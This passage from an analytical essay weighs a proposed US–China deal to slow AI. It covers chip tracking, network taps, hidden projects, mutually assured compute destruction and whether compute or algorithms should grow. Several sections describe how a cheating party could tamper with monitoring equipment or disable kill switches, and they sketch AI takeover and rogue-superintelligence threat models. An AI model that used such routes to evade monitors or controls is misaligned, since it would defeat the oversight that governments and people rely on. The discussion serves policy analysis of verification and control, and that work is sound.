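Irving would slow AI development now and widen the range of safety research. He thinks extra safety researchers at AI companies add less and less, so he would like some to move to governments or nonprofits. His own nonprofit, Resolution, combines small experiments with mathematical models of problems that should appear only above human level, so part of its work could continue even if nobody trained a new frontier model. This work brings back some of the theorising that Belrose distrusted, but researchers can now check parts of it against real systems and use AI to search for counterexamples and verify proofs. The work could be useful without a complete proof of safety. If researchers showed that a training method must fail above human level, companies would know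 to abandon it, and governments would have a reason to extend the slowdown.

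## Using the time to reach an agreement between the United States and China

Several of these research plans would take years, far longer than the American lead of roughly six months, so they would probably require China's agreement. An agreement is hard to get during a race because each government fears falling behind while it negotiates, and neither can check whether the other has stopped.

A slowdown could make it easier for the United States and China to reach an agreement. A government that holds back its own companies gives up something valuable, which makes its offer more believable than words alone would. A slowdown would also give diplomats time to negotiate and engineers time to build monitoring equipment and install it in data centres.

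Without a slowdown, a deal may come too late to help. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team has run about 100 war games about the future of AI. In a fair number of them, though not most, the United States and China agree to something as drastic as unplugging their data centres until they understand what is going on. They usually do this only after a disaster, such as a superintelligent AI going rogue. Players don't answer to voters or investors, so the games are weak evidence that real governments would agree.

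Astral Codex Ten estimates that monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. If governments began work in December 2026, it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028, 7 to 19 months after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. A 60–90-day waiting period would delay that automation by only about two months. A 15% cap on research compute might delay it by about a year, which could be just enough if the preparation went well.

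Negotiation would take time too. Kokotajlo expects something closer to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than to a treaty that leaders sign before going home. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, even though the two countries would still distrust each other. The Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project while the two countries were allies, and their alliance had seemed out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

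### Slowing down first or negotiating first

Kokotajlo came to favor putting domestic rules before an international deal partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic issues might drive each country's AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A conceded too much by assuming that the United States would regulate its companies only if China did the same. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do.

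He suggests that, as a first step, companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50%. Greenblatt's equation for research speed gives a similar estimate. If labour is unchanged, cutting research compute from 50% to 20% of the total reduces the rate of progress to (20/50)⁰·⁴⁵, or 66%, of its previous level, a slowdown of about 34%.

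A slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They learn partly from public information. Everyone could see that Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents was paying off, so other companies invested in them too. Chinese companies also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American companies as well, though little about this is public. The AI Futures Project points out that if the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

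How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work, and Kokotajlo gives no figure for that share. Suppose both countries now advance at the same speed, with the United States six months ahead, and the United States then halves its speed.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | China's speed afterwards | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
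| None | 100% | 1 year |
| 50% | 75% | 2 years |
| 80% | 60% | 5 years |
| All | 50% | Never |

Even in the first row of the table, the United States would have a year to negotiate, and in the second it would have enough time to prepare the monitoring technology. China would also have less to copy as it caught up, so the last part of the gap would close more slowly than the table implies.

The argument for negotiating before slowing down is that a country should not give away what it could trade. If American companies are already slowing down, China gets some of the benefit of a deal without accepting inspectors. The United States can reduce this problem by making the slowdown temporary and saying that its companies will speed up again if China does not join. China would then have a deadline, although it might doubt that an American government under pressure from worried voters would let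 its companies race again.

During a domestic slowdown, the United States gains by keeping American algorithms from China, but under Plan A's deal, companies would publish them. The algorithms are therefore one of the main things the United States has to offer in negotiations, and they lose that value if China has already stolen them.

### Finding and inspecting the chips

Plan A proposes a verification system designed for two governments that expect each other to cheat. It starts with new chips, which are the easiest to control. As Astral Codex Ten explains, only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to the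 factories to track where the chips go.

The next task is to find the chips that companies have already sold. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which can use as much electricity as a power plant produces and are very hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This is the basis for the estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

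Satellites could provide a check that does not rely on either government's records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how well satellite images reveal the construction and operation of large data centres, about which public information is often incomplete. Images can reveal an undeclared site, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

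For that, inspectors from each country would install monitoring equipment in the other's licensed data centres and check that nobody had tampered with it. One candidate is a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates separate costs for two kinds of traffic:

- Between a data centre and the outside world, there is little enough traffic to tap at an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. For a data centre that costs $10 billion, this is less than $1 million.
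- Inside the data centre, chips exchange far more data, and delays matter more. Inspectors would probably have to introduce the taps in stages and record random samples, at a cost of roughly 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million for the same data centre.

The traffic inside a data centre matters because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data. Cankaya thinks operators could probably add taps on this traffic to existing data centres, and the cost is close to the 0.1–1% that 80,000 Hours gives for verification hardware. The main obstacles are therefore time and trust in the equipment. MIRI's draft treaty also relies on chip tracking and inspections.

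Inspectors also need to be able to recognise a violation. Kokotajlo worries that a company could disguise dangerous training as harmless alignment research, or do it in the month between auditors' visits. Under total research transparency, data centres would publish their research logs online as the work happened, so rival companies and foreign governments could look for problems too.

A deal could also be difficult because China may not know where all of its own chips are. American export controls have encouraged smuggling, and smugglers don't tell the Chinese government what they bring in. Even if China sincerely wanted a deal, it could be unable to prove that it had no secret data centre, because American negotiators would suspect that it had hidden the missing chips. Kokotajlo says that, for a deal, it matters more that China can find its chips than that the United States can. He would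 either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

Critics also fear that governments would use the monitoring to spy on everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules exist so that both countries know where the chips are. This answers the objection to chip tracking better than the objection to taps. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to readable data from nearly all AI use, at a time when people ask AI about almost everything. Plan A exempts some chips from storing users' conversations, but by the critique's figures this exemption would eventually cover only about 0.1% of the permitted compute, and most of that would be only partly protected.

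Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work if much more of the compute had this protection. He thinks every other plan except a complete shutdown carries a greater danger of surveillance than Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. The critic objects that a government could still remove the protection later, and that Plan A has no mechanism to prevent that.

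### What a hidden project could do

Plan A assumes that China would use the missing 1.5% of its chips to build the most dangerous military AI it could. If that AI set off an intelligence explosion, China could gain a decisive advantage over everyone who had kept to the deal.

In the story, the Chinese Communist Party puts the project under a hydroelectric power station. The project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of computing power. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research.

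Greenblatt's equation gives a rough idea of how slowly the hidden project would move. Suppose one leading company had a fifth of the world's research compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents, and the project had a fortieth as much as the company. With the same amount of research labour, the project would work at (1/40)⁰·⁴⁵, or 19%, of the company's speed, so it would take about five years to match the company's progress in one year. If AIs did all the research and had to run on the same chips, the project would also have a fortieth of the labour, and the same progress would take 40 years. The paper's estimate of more than a decade lies between these figures.

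The estimate could be too high if the project gets better algorithms from outside. Total research transparency makes this more likely, because a secret laboratory could read everything the open ones published. This is one reason Plan A relies more on additional hardware than on new algorithms. The estimate could also be too low, because chips wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks most of them fail after about five years. If so, the project would need replacements from factories that have many inspectors on site.

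The project would also have to stay secret the whole time. The authors think governments would very likely discover a project of this size. In the story, lie detectors and better monitoring have made governments confident by 2040 that no such project exists. Without those inventions, governments would have to rely more on ordinary espionage, and the authors are less sure that this would work.

The people most afraid of hidden projects tend to think that a small group with modest hardware could reach superintelligence quickly. Kokotajlo replies that they should then fear the present race even more, because if a secret project could do it in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. If progress instead depends heavily on compute, hidden projects are slow and a deal is easier to enforce. This is a good argument against racing,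 but it does not make a deal safe if modest hardware is enough, because even a small violation could then defeat the deal.

The commenter also argues that a hidden AI would be more dangerous in Plan A's world than after a total shutdown, because it could take control of existing robots, drones and data centres. One of Plan A's authors thinks the opposite may be true, because a project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage over countries that already had advanced AI but could have a large one over countries that had given AI up.

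### Why each side might sign or refuse

American officials might want a deal even if they did not fear misaligned AI. Kokotajlo argues that whoever wins the race inside the United States, whether a president or the head of a company, could use superintelligence to become a dictator. Soldiers, company employees and ordinary citizens therefore have reason to want limits. Other countries might also go to war to avoid being at America's mercy. A deal would most need the support of the president and the chief executives, but he admits that the argument is weakest for them, since they may be tempted to race and keep the power for themselves.

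Being behind gives China a different reason to sign. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe that time is on their side. He does not expect them to want a deal while they believe both. More incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might change their minds about the danger. They might also realise that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and that the United States has too much compute for them to catch up by then.

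Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. The difference between the two sites suggests that China could not quickly close its overall compute gap with the United States, though it does not measure that gap.

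China's leaders may still not think they are losing. The LessWrong critique puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and doubts that anyone knows whether it will grow. China is ahead in electric cars, batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies. Its leaders would have to conclude within a few years that an eight-month gap in one technology was dangerous enough to justify accepting some of the most intrusive inspections in history. The critique suggests that Plan A may assume China will come to share its view of AI.

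Kokotajlo conceded that the argument for China signing becomes much weaker if it catches up, or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually does. The critic accepted this.

The reply explains why one country would probably want a deal, but both have to sign. They might both refuse if each thought it was winning, and something like this may already be happening. A domestic slowdown would shrink the US lead, which would make Washington keener on a deal and Beijing less keen. Kokotajlo tentatively guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting one, because the leading country can always tell itself that the situation is fine.

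A deal also has to divide the advantages between the two countries. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections could ease each country's fear that the other will cheat, but they would not settle the disagreement over who should be ahead.

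Plan A proposes that the United States give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its lead in compute. Kokotajlo does not insist on these terms and would let negotiators add or remove concessions until both sides could accept the deal. This flexibility is reasonable for a proposal written years before any talks, but it leaves open whether any terms would satisfy both governments. The deal would also let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed, which gives both another reason to hesitate.

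### Diplomacy in 2026

Chinese officials reacted badly to Amodei's September essay, in which he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and the commerce ministry criticised the essay too (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Chip controls may preserve the lead that makes a deal attractive to China, but they also make it easier for Beijing to dismiss talk of a slowdown as a way of holding China back.

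Trump was no more receptive. The day after the essay appeared, he played down calls for his administration to slow AI, said the United States was ahead, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan).

Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington later that month went better than these exchanges suggested. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, and that they scheduled talks on AI for November. According to *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (Naharnet, 2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

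Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, said the visit had included the first "AI Dialogue" between the two countries. In remarks in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he called on both countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and said the November round would deal with the misuse of AI. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, especially if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers. But a hotline does not limit what either side builds or let anyone inspect a data centre.

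Other governments have tried to widen the discussion. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

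Influential Chinese experts still oppose a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Gao wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. That position rules out Plan A's limits on capability for now, but the two countries could still begin joint work on monitoring equipment without slowing AI development.

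## Growing AI through hardware or algorithms, and what happens if a deal fails

If the United States and China agreed to control the pace of AI, they could choose whether progress came from more compute or better algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six a year. If the factor for algorithms is three, the combined effect each year is equivalent to using 15 times as much compute. Freezing algorithms would reduce that to five times, and freezing compute would reduce it to three.

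Plan A restrains algorithmic progress and lets compute grow. Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought leans towards the reverse in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). He would ban new data centres and chip factories at first, and raise capabilities slowly through better software.

### Why Plan A relies on hardware

Extra compute lets developers use safer designs. For example, they can build a very large model that reasons in readable words instead of a smaller one that reasons in neuralese. Kokotajlo suggested that neuralese might be five times as efficient. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year in the first years of Plan A, so one year of new chips would make up for that difference. Davidson agrees that being able to use safer designs is a big advantage of extra compute.

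AI growth through hardware leaks less to covert projects than growth through algorithms. It is also easier to undo, because governments can switch off or destroy chips but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm.

Hardware growth is also easier to predict than algorithmic progress. A commenter on Forethought's essay worries that someone might find a method that learns from far less data and keeps learning while in use, which could raise capabilities suddenly. Someone replying in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* points out that breakthroughs that need far less than frontier compute have been rare.

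Plan A still has to slow algorithmic progress, and regulators may not be good at it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a harmless-looking paper about training data. The company's model turns out to be subtly smarter, but the paper leaves out the details. By the time an overworked American agency of 200 people has raised the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, half that pace would still mean a 243-fold improvement over ten years. Plan A does expect some algorithmic progress, partly because alignment research will improve algorithms as a side effect.

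### How fast an intelligence explosion could become

If the deal collapsed, whoever controlled the new chips could use them for an intelligence explosion. Davidson compares accumulating the chips to piling up dry tinder inside a city while holding back a fire at the gates.

His calculation starts from a supplement to Plan A, in which the world's compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year (0.1–0.3 orders of magnitude). At the first rate, compute grows about 100-fold in three years. Growing about 100-fold again takes seven more years, one at the first rate and six at the middle of the second range.

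The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of *G*, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ *G*).

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
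| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

The result for 2040 depends heavily on both assumptions. The explosion would be about 240 times as fast with the slowest growth in the supplement's range, and about 1,600 times as fast with the fastest. Greenblatt's equation for research speed gives a factor of only 2.8 for each tenfold increase in compute if research labour stays the same. With that factor, the explosion would be 63 times as fast in 2040, and a year's progress would take about six days. If AIs did all the research and their numbers grew with the chips, the factor would be 10 and a year's progress would take less than an hour.

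A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that compute is not the only input. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips will not shorten that week. If a tenth of the year is waiting that nobody can speed up, the explosion takes about 37 days even when everything else goes 600 times faster. AIs might find ways around many of these delays, but the commenter doubts they could avoid nearly all of them at once. Five weeks would give a rival much more time to respond than 14 hours, but still far less than a year.

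Unused algorithms would also build up. Under Plan A, the participating governments decide which published techniques are too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones almost immediately. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and software to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. Each might fear that another would start one first, which would give them all a reason to cheat.

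How much these dangers count against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. If racing ahead were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. But Davidson also considers a world in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that world, the extra chips could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

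That second world was still possible in September 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated whether AI's help with research was enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or staff. They calculated that this requires a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure had been about 9% since coding agents arrived, although it was rising. They list compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, and Plan A would supply thousands of times more of it. METR's November finding that Anthropic was progressing nearly twice as fast with AI help makes it less safe to assume that limited compute would have prevented an explosion.

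### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, under which each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. The United States would build nearly all of its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. 80,000 Hours explains that either country could then destroy the other's data centres without killing people or starting a world war, which would be much harder if they were on the rival's home soil.

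The chips would also have a kill switch. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

Destroying data centres would not be enough later on, because a country with advanced chip factories and billions of robots could quickly build new ones. The United States and China would therefore also keep their factories and robots in special economic zones that the other could easily destroy. Each would hold a reserve of compute in *cold storage*, out of the other's reach and about as large as its total before the deal. If each destroyed the other's data centres and zones, the balance of compute would return to roughly what it was before the deal.

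A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought Mongolia's electricity grid was far too small for the plan. A co-author replied that AI on this scale would need new power stations anyway, so the United States might as well build them in Mongolia. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both have their own interests and could demand something in return for taking part. He adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a situation stable.

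### Whether the threat would work

First, Davidson doubts that a country would detect cheating in time. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a day, inspectors who need several days will be too late. The cheater might also have tampered with the monitoring equipment beforehand, perhaps after using millions of expert-level AIs to search it for weaknesses. He suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that people strengthening the equipment also have to study its weaknesses.

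Even if the rival destroyed the data centres halfway through the intelligence explosion, the cheater might already have copied out its models and discoveries, and would then lead the race to rebuild. Plan A's slow data connections protect discoveries less well than model weights, because a description of a new algorithm could be short enough to send quickly.

Second, the rival might be unable to destroy the data centres fast enough. The cheater could have secretly disabled the kill switches, or it could disrupt the rival's military and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping a country's armed forces out of the whole region around its own data centres. This becomes harder to arrange once more than two countries can start an intelligence explosion. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to trust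 China to destroy the ones it could reach. China and Europe could also cheat together, and the United States could not stop them on its own.

Third, the rival might choose not to act, which worries Davidson most. Nuclear deterrence keeps countries from attacking each other because each fears retaliation, but Plan A needs a country to attack when it discovers cheating. If the United States cheats, China knows that if it destroys American data centres, the United States will destroy Chinese ones in return. That fear could stop China from enforcing the deal. China could join the race instead, and both countries would keep their data centres.

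A simple calculation shows what China's leaders would have to believe. Let *p* be the probability that the United States has really cheated, and let *d* be how much destroying its data centres would then reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be *L* times as bad for China as losing its own data centres, factories and robots, acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > 1.

If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the destruction and the cheating is certain, the destruction has to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points. If the probability *p* that the cheating is real is only 50%, it has to lower the risk by more than 20 points. Better monitoring would raise *p*, which supports the view of the reader on Forethought's site that good enough verification would solve most of these problems. But monitoring would not reduce the losses from the destruction.

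The cost would be enormous. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP. Davidson argues that by the late 2030s, the factories and robots at risk would make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying a country's industry. New leaders might also be less afraid of misaligned AI than those who signed the deal.

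The threat can deter cheating without being certain. A government might decide that even a one-in-three chance of losing most of its industry is too high. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals might accept much worse odds.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and save the days that leaders might spend deliberating. But a false alarm could destroy most of two economies, so detection would need to be extremely reliable, and Davidson's first doubt is whether it would be.

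Mowshowitz treats the worry about built-up compute as already answered by Plan A, partly through mutual destruction. The AI Futures Project knew of the problem, since Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. But Davidson's three doubts are about whether that answer would work.

### The earlier proposal for deterrence

Mutually assured compute destruction resembles *mutual assured AI malfunction*, an idea proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If a country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might begin with espionage and cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. The three men recommended that countries make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and be sufficiently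 open with rivals about what happens inside them.

Their proposal does not depend on a treaty or on countries moving their data centres abroad. It also allows a more limited response, which may make the threat easier to believe. A country could ruin one training run with a cyberattack without having to destroy a rival's industry or expecting to lose its own. But without treaty inspectors, countries would find it harder to know when a rival had gone too far, and bombing a data centre on a rival's territory could start a war. Plan A's foreign sites and kill switches address both problems but put much more of the economy at risk.

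Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Hendrycks complained that Plan A did not cite this work, although he had pointed out the omission before publication. He considers his proposal more general and says that about a third of its discussion of deterrence concerns verification, including verification among several countries. The authors called the omission an oversight and promised to add a reference.

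### What the deal would do for China

Davidson's other big worry is that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal failed. He gives these shares of the world's compute:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage, which matches the shares before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| All compute under Plan A in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The United States would start with ten times as much compute as China and end up with less than twice as much. China would also have the same algorithms, because companies would have to publish them. If the deal collapsed and neither country destroyed the other's data centres, China would be in a far better position to race than it is today, and it would have a stronger manufacturing industry. Davidson fears that China could then gain a decisive advantage, which he thinks would probably produce a single global dictator.

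If both countries carried out the threat, the American advantage would return to ten to one, though China would still have the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Because of the shares, China would lose much of its relative position by enforcing the deal, while the United States would improve its own. An American threat to punish cheating is therefore more credible than a Chinese one, and China could even suspect that the United States wanted the deal to fail.

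When a commenter objected that a pause would use up the American lead, one of Plan A's authors replied that by 2040 governments would be confident that no covert project existed. That reply addresses hidden rivals, but the commenter was also thinking of open ones. If the deal collapsed, dozens of companies with the same published algorithms might be able to build superintelligence. Cold storage addresses that concern better, provided somebody carries out the destruction.

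Davidson does not think this worry is decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. He would still like to see versions that better preserve the present balance.

### Freezing hardware instead

If governments stopped the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly, a failed deal would leave far fewer chips for an intelligence explosion. There would also be fewer data centres that governments might need to bomb. With fewer chips, the explosion would be slower, which would give governments more time to notice cheating and less reason to cheat out of fear.

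The drawback is that developers would need efficient designs sooner, possibly including neuralese. Davidson replies that they will have to learn to align such designs eventually, because someone will always be tempted to use a banned design that is much more efficient. Under Plan A, very capable AIs with readable reasoning would work on neuralese after people had learned to trust them. Under the alternative, developers would get AI help with neuralese earlier, starting with weaker AIs. He adds that an aligned AI could perhaps enforce a ban on such designs forever.

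The other main drawback is leaks to covert projects. Davidson would limit these by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute. He would also have companies design their chips and software to work together, so that stolen software would run very inefficiently on a covert project's hardware.

Davidson mainly argues that starting with algorithms keeps more options open. If neuralese proves too hard to align, governments can allow more chips, although building them takes time. If they start with hardware and find they cannot verify the deal or destroy data centres quickly, they have to get rid of chips and factories that people already depend on. Davidson is unsure which route is safer overall and suspects that the AI Futures Project is unsure too. Since governments will learn more as they go, he would begin with the choice that is easier to reverse.

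A problem with this argument is that knowledge is also hard to reverse. If governments spent five years improving algorithms and then switched to hardware, the better algorithms would remain, and new chips would make them more powerful. The switch would be easy, but the world would not end up where it would have been if hardware had come first.

Others would restrict hardware more severely. One participant in the discussion of Plan A would let algorithms improve but heavily limit compute, which might gain 15–30 years. Another would dismantle chip factories and the machines that make their equipment. Rebuilding that supply chain and training leading models again might take 10–20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed deal. One of Plan A's authors thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, except that it could give a covert project a bigger advantage.

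### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

Each route requires governments to hold back one input while the other keeps growing. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and some algorithms are much more useful on large models than small ones.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined how much compute researchers need to develop a new algorithm. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations in *pretraining*, the first main stage of training, that were used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various limits.

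Even a very strict limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Researchers developed the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also expects American export controls to do little to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for this kind of research.

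His figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later work needed to show that an idea succeeds in large models, and the private methods of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so they understate how much compute the research took. But researchers under a limit would use their compute more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it. The compute needed for an innovation is also rising. If the trend continues, by 2028 the typical innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a limit at that level might slow progress.

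Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how the gains from better algorithms vary with scale. An earlier estimate was that algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. For small models, the improvements they tested and several others with published estimates together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

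They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, but at a better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the compute of 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
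| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like steady progress from new algorithms may therefore have come from using a few older ideas with more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

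The evidence for this is indirect. The largest model in the study had 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, so the figures for 2023 come from a long extrapolation that is sensitive to small errors in the trend. The total is also lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The study ends at 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

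The conclusions of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues can both be right. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but its greatest benefits appeared only when companies trained much larger models. A limit on compute may therefore do little to stop researchers from having ideas, but it may make it harder to recognise the best ones and benefit from them.

This changes how quickly a fixed limit would lose its effect. At the rate MIRI's researchers assume, a fixed amount of compute can do after five years what would have taken 243 times as much at the start. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach and colleagues' rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which would mean a gain of about 8-fold or 98-fold over five years. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations is far above the scale of these experiments, so the lower figure may be too optimistic. But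 even at the higher rate, a limit on training would stay effective for longer than MIRI assumes.

A covert project would also gain less from published algorithms if their benefits grew with scale, which supports Davidson's idea of favouring such algorithms. But Plan A's hypothetical project with 500,000 H100s could carry out more than 10²⁷ operations a year, far more than the largest training runs of 2025 used. It could therefore use almost any algorithm that works at the scale of those runs.

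The same finding is less favorable to Plan A. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, a new technique may add much more capability when a developer has more compute. A technique that governments banned in 2030 could then be far more powerful on the chips of 2040, so accumulated hardware and algorithms would make each other more dangerous. Freezing hardware would not completely avoid this, because researchers could still find algorithms whose full value appeared only after governments allowed more chips.

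Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute will grow more slowly even without a deal, because larger projects take longer to complete, and that researchers may find it harder to get compute for experiments. If algorithms also improve more slowly over the next few years, governments will have better evidence that limiting hardware slows algorithmic progress. AI's growing role in research will make this evidence harder to interpret, since it could speed up algorithmic progress at the same time.

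## Using the time to spread control of AI and prepare society

Solving alignment would not settle who controls the aligned AI. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company built an aligned superintelligence during a race, a tiny group of people, possibly one person, would control the world's only such systems for some months. The AIs would present this group with various ways to proceed, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

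### How a fast race concentrates power

Faster AI research turns small leads into large ones. If research runs at ten times its old pace, a company three months ahead of its rivals has a lead that would once have taken two and a half years to build. The company can also run as many copies of its best AI as its chips allow.

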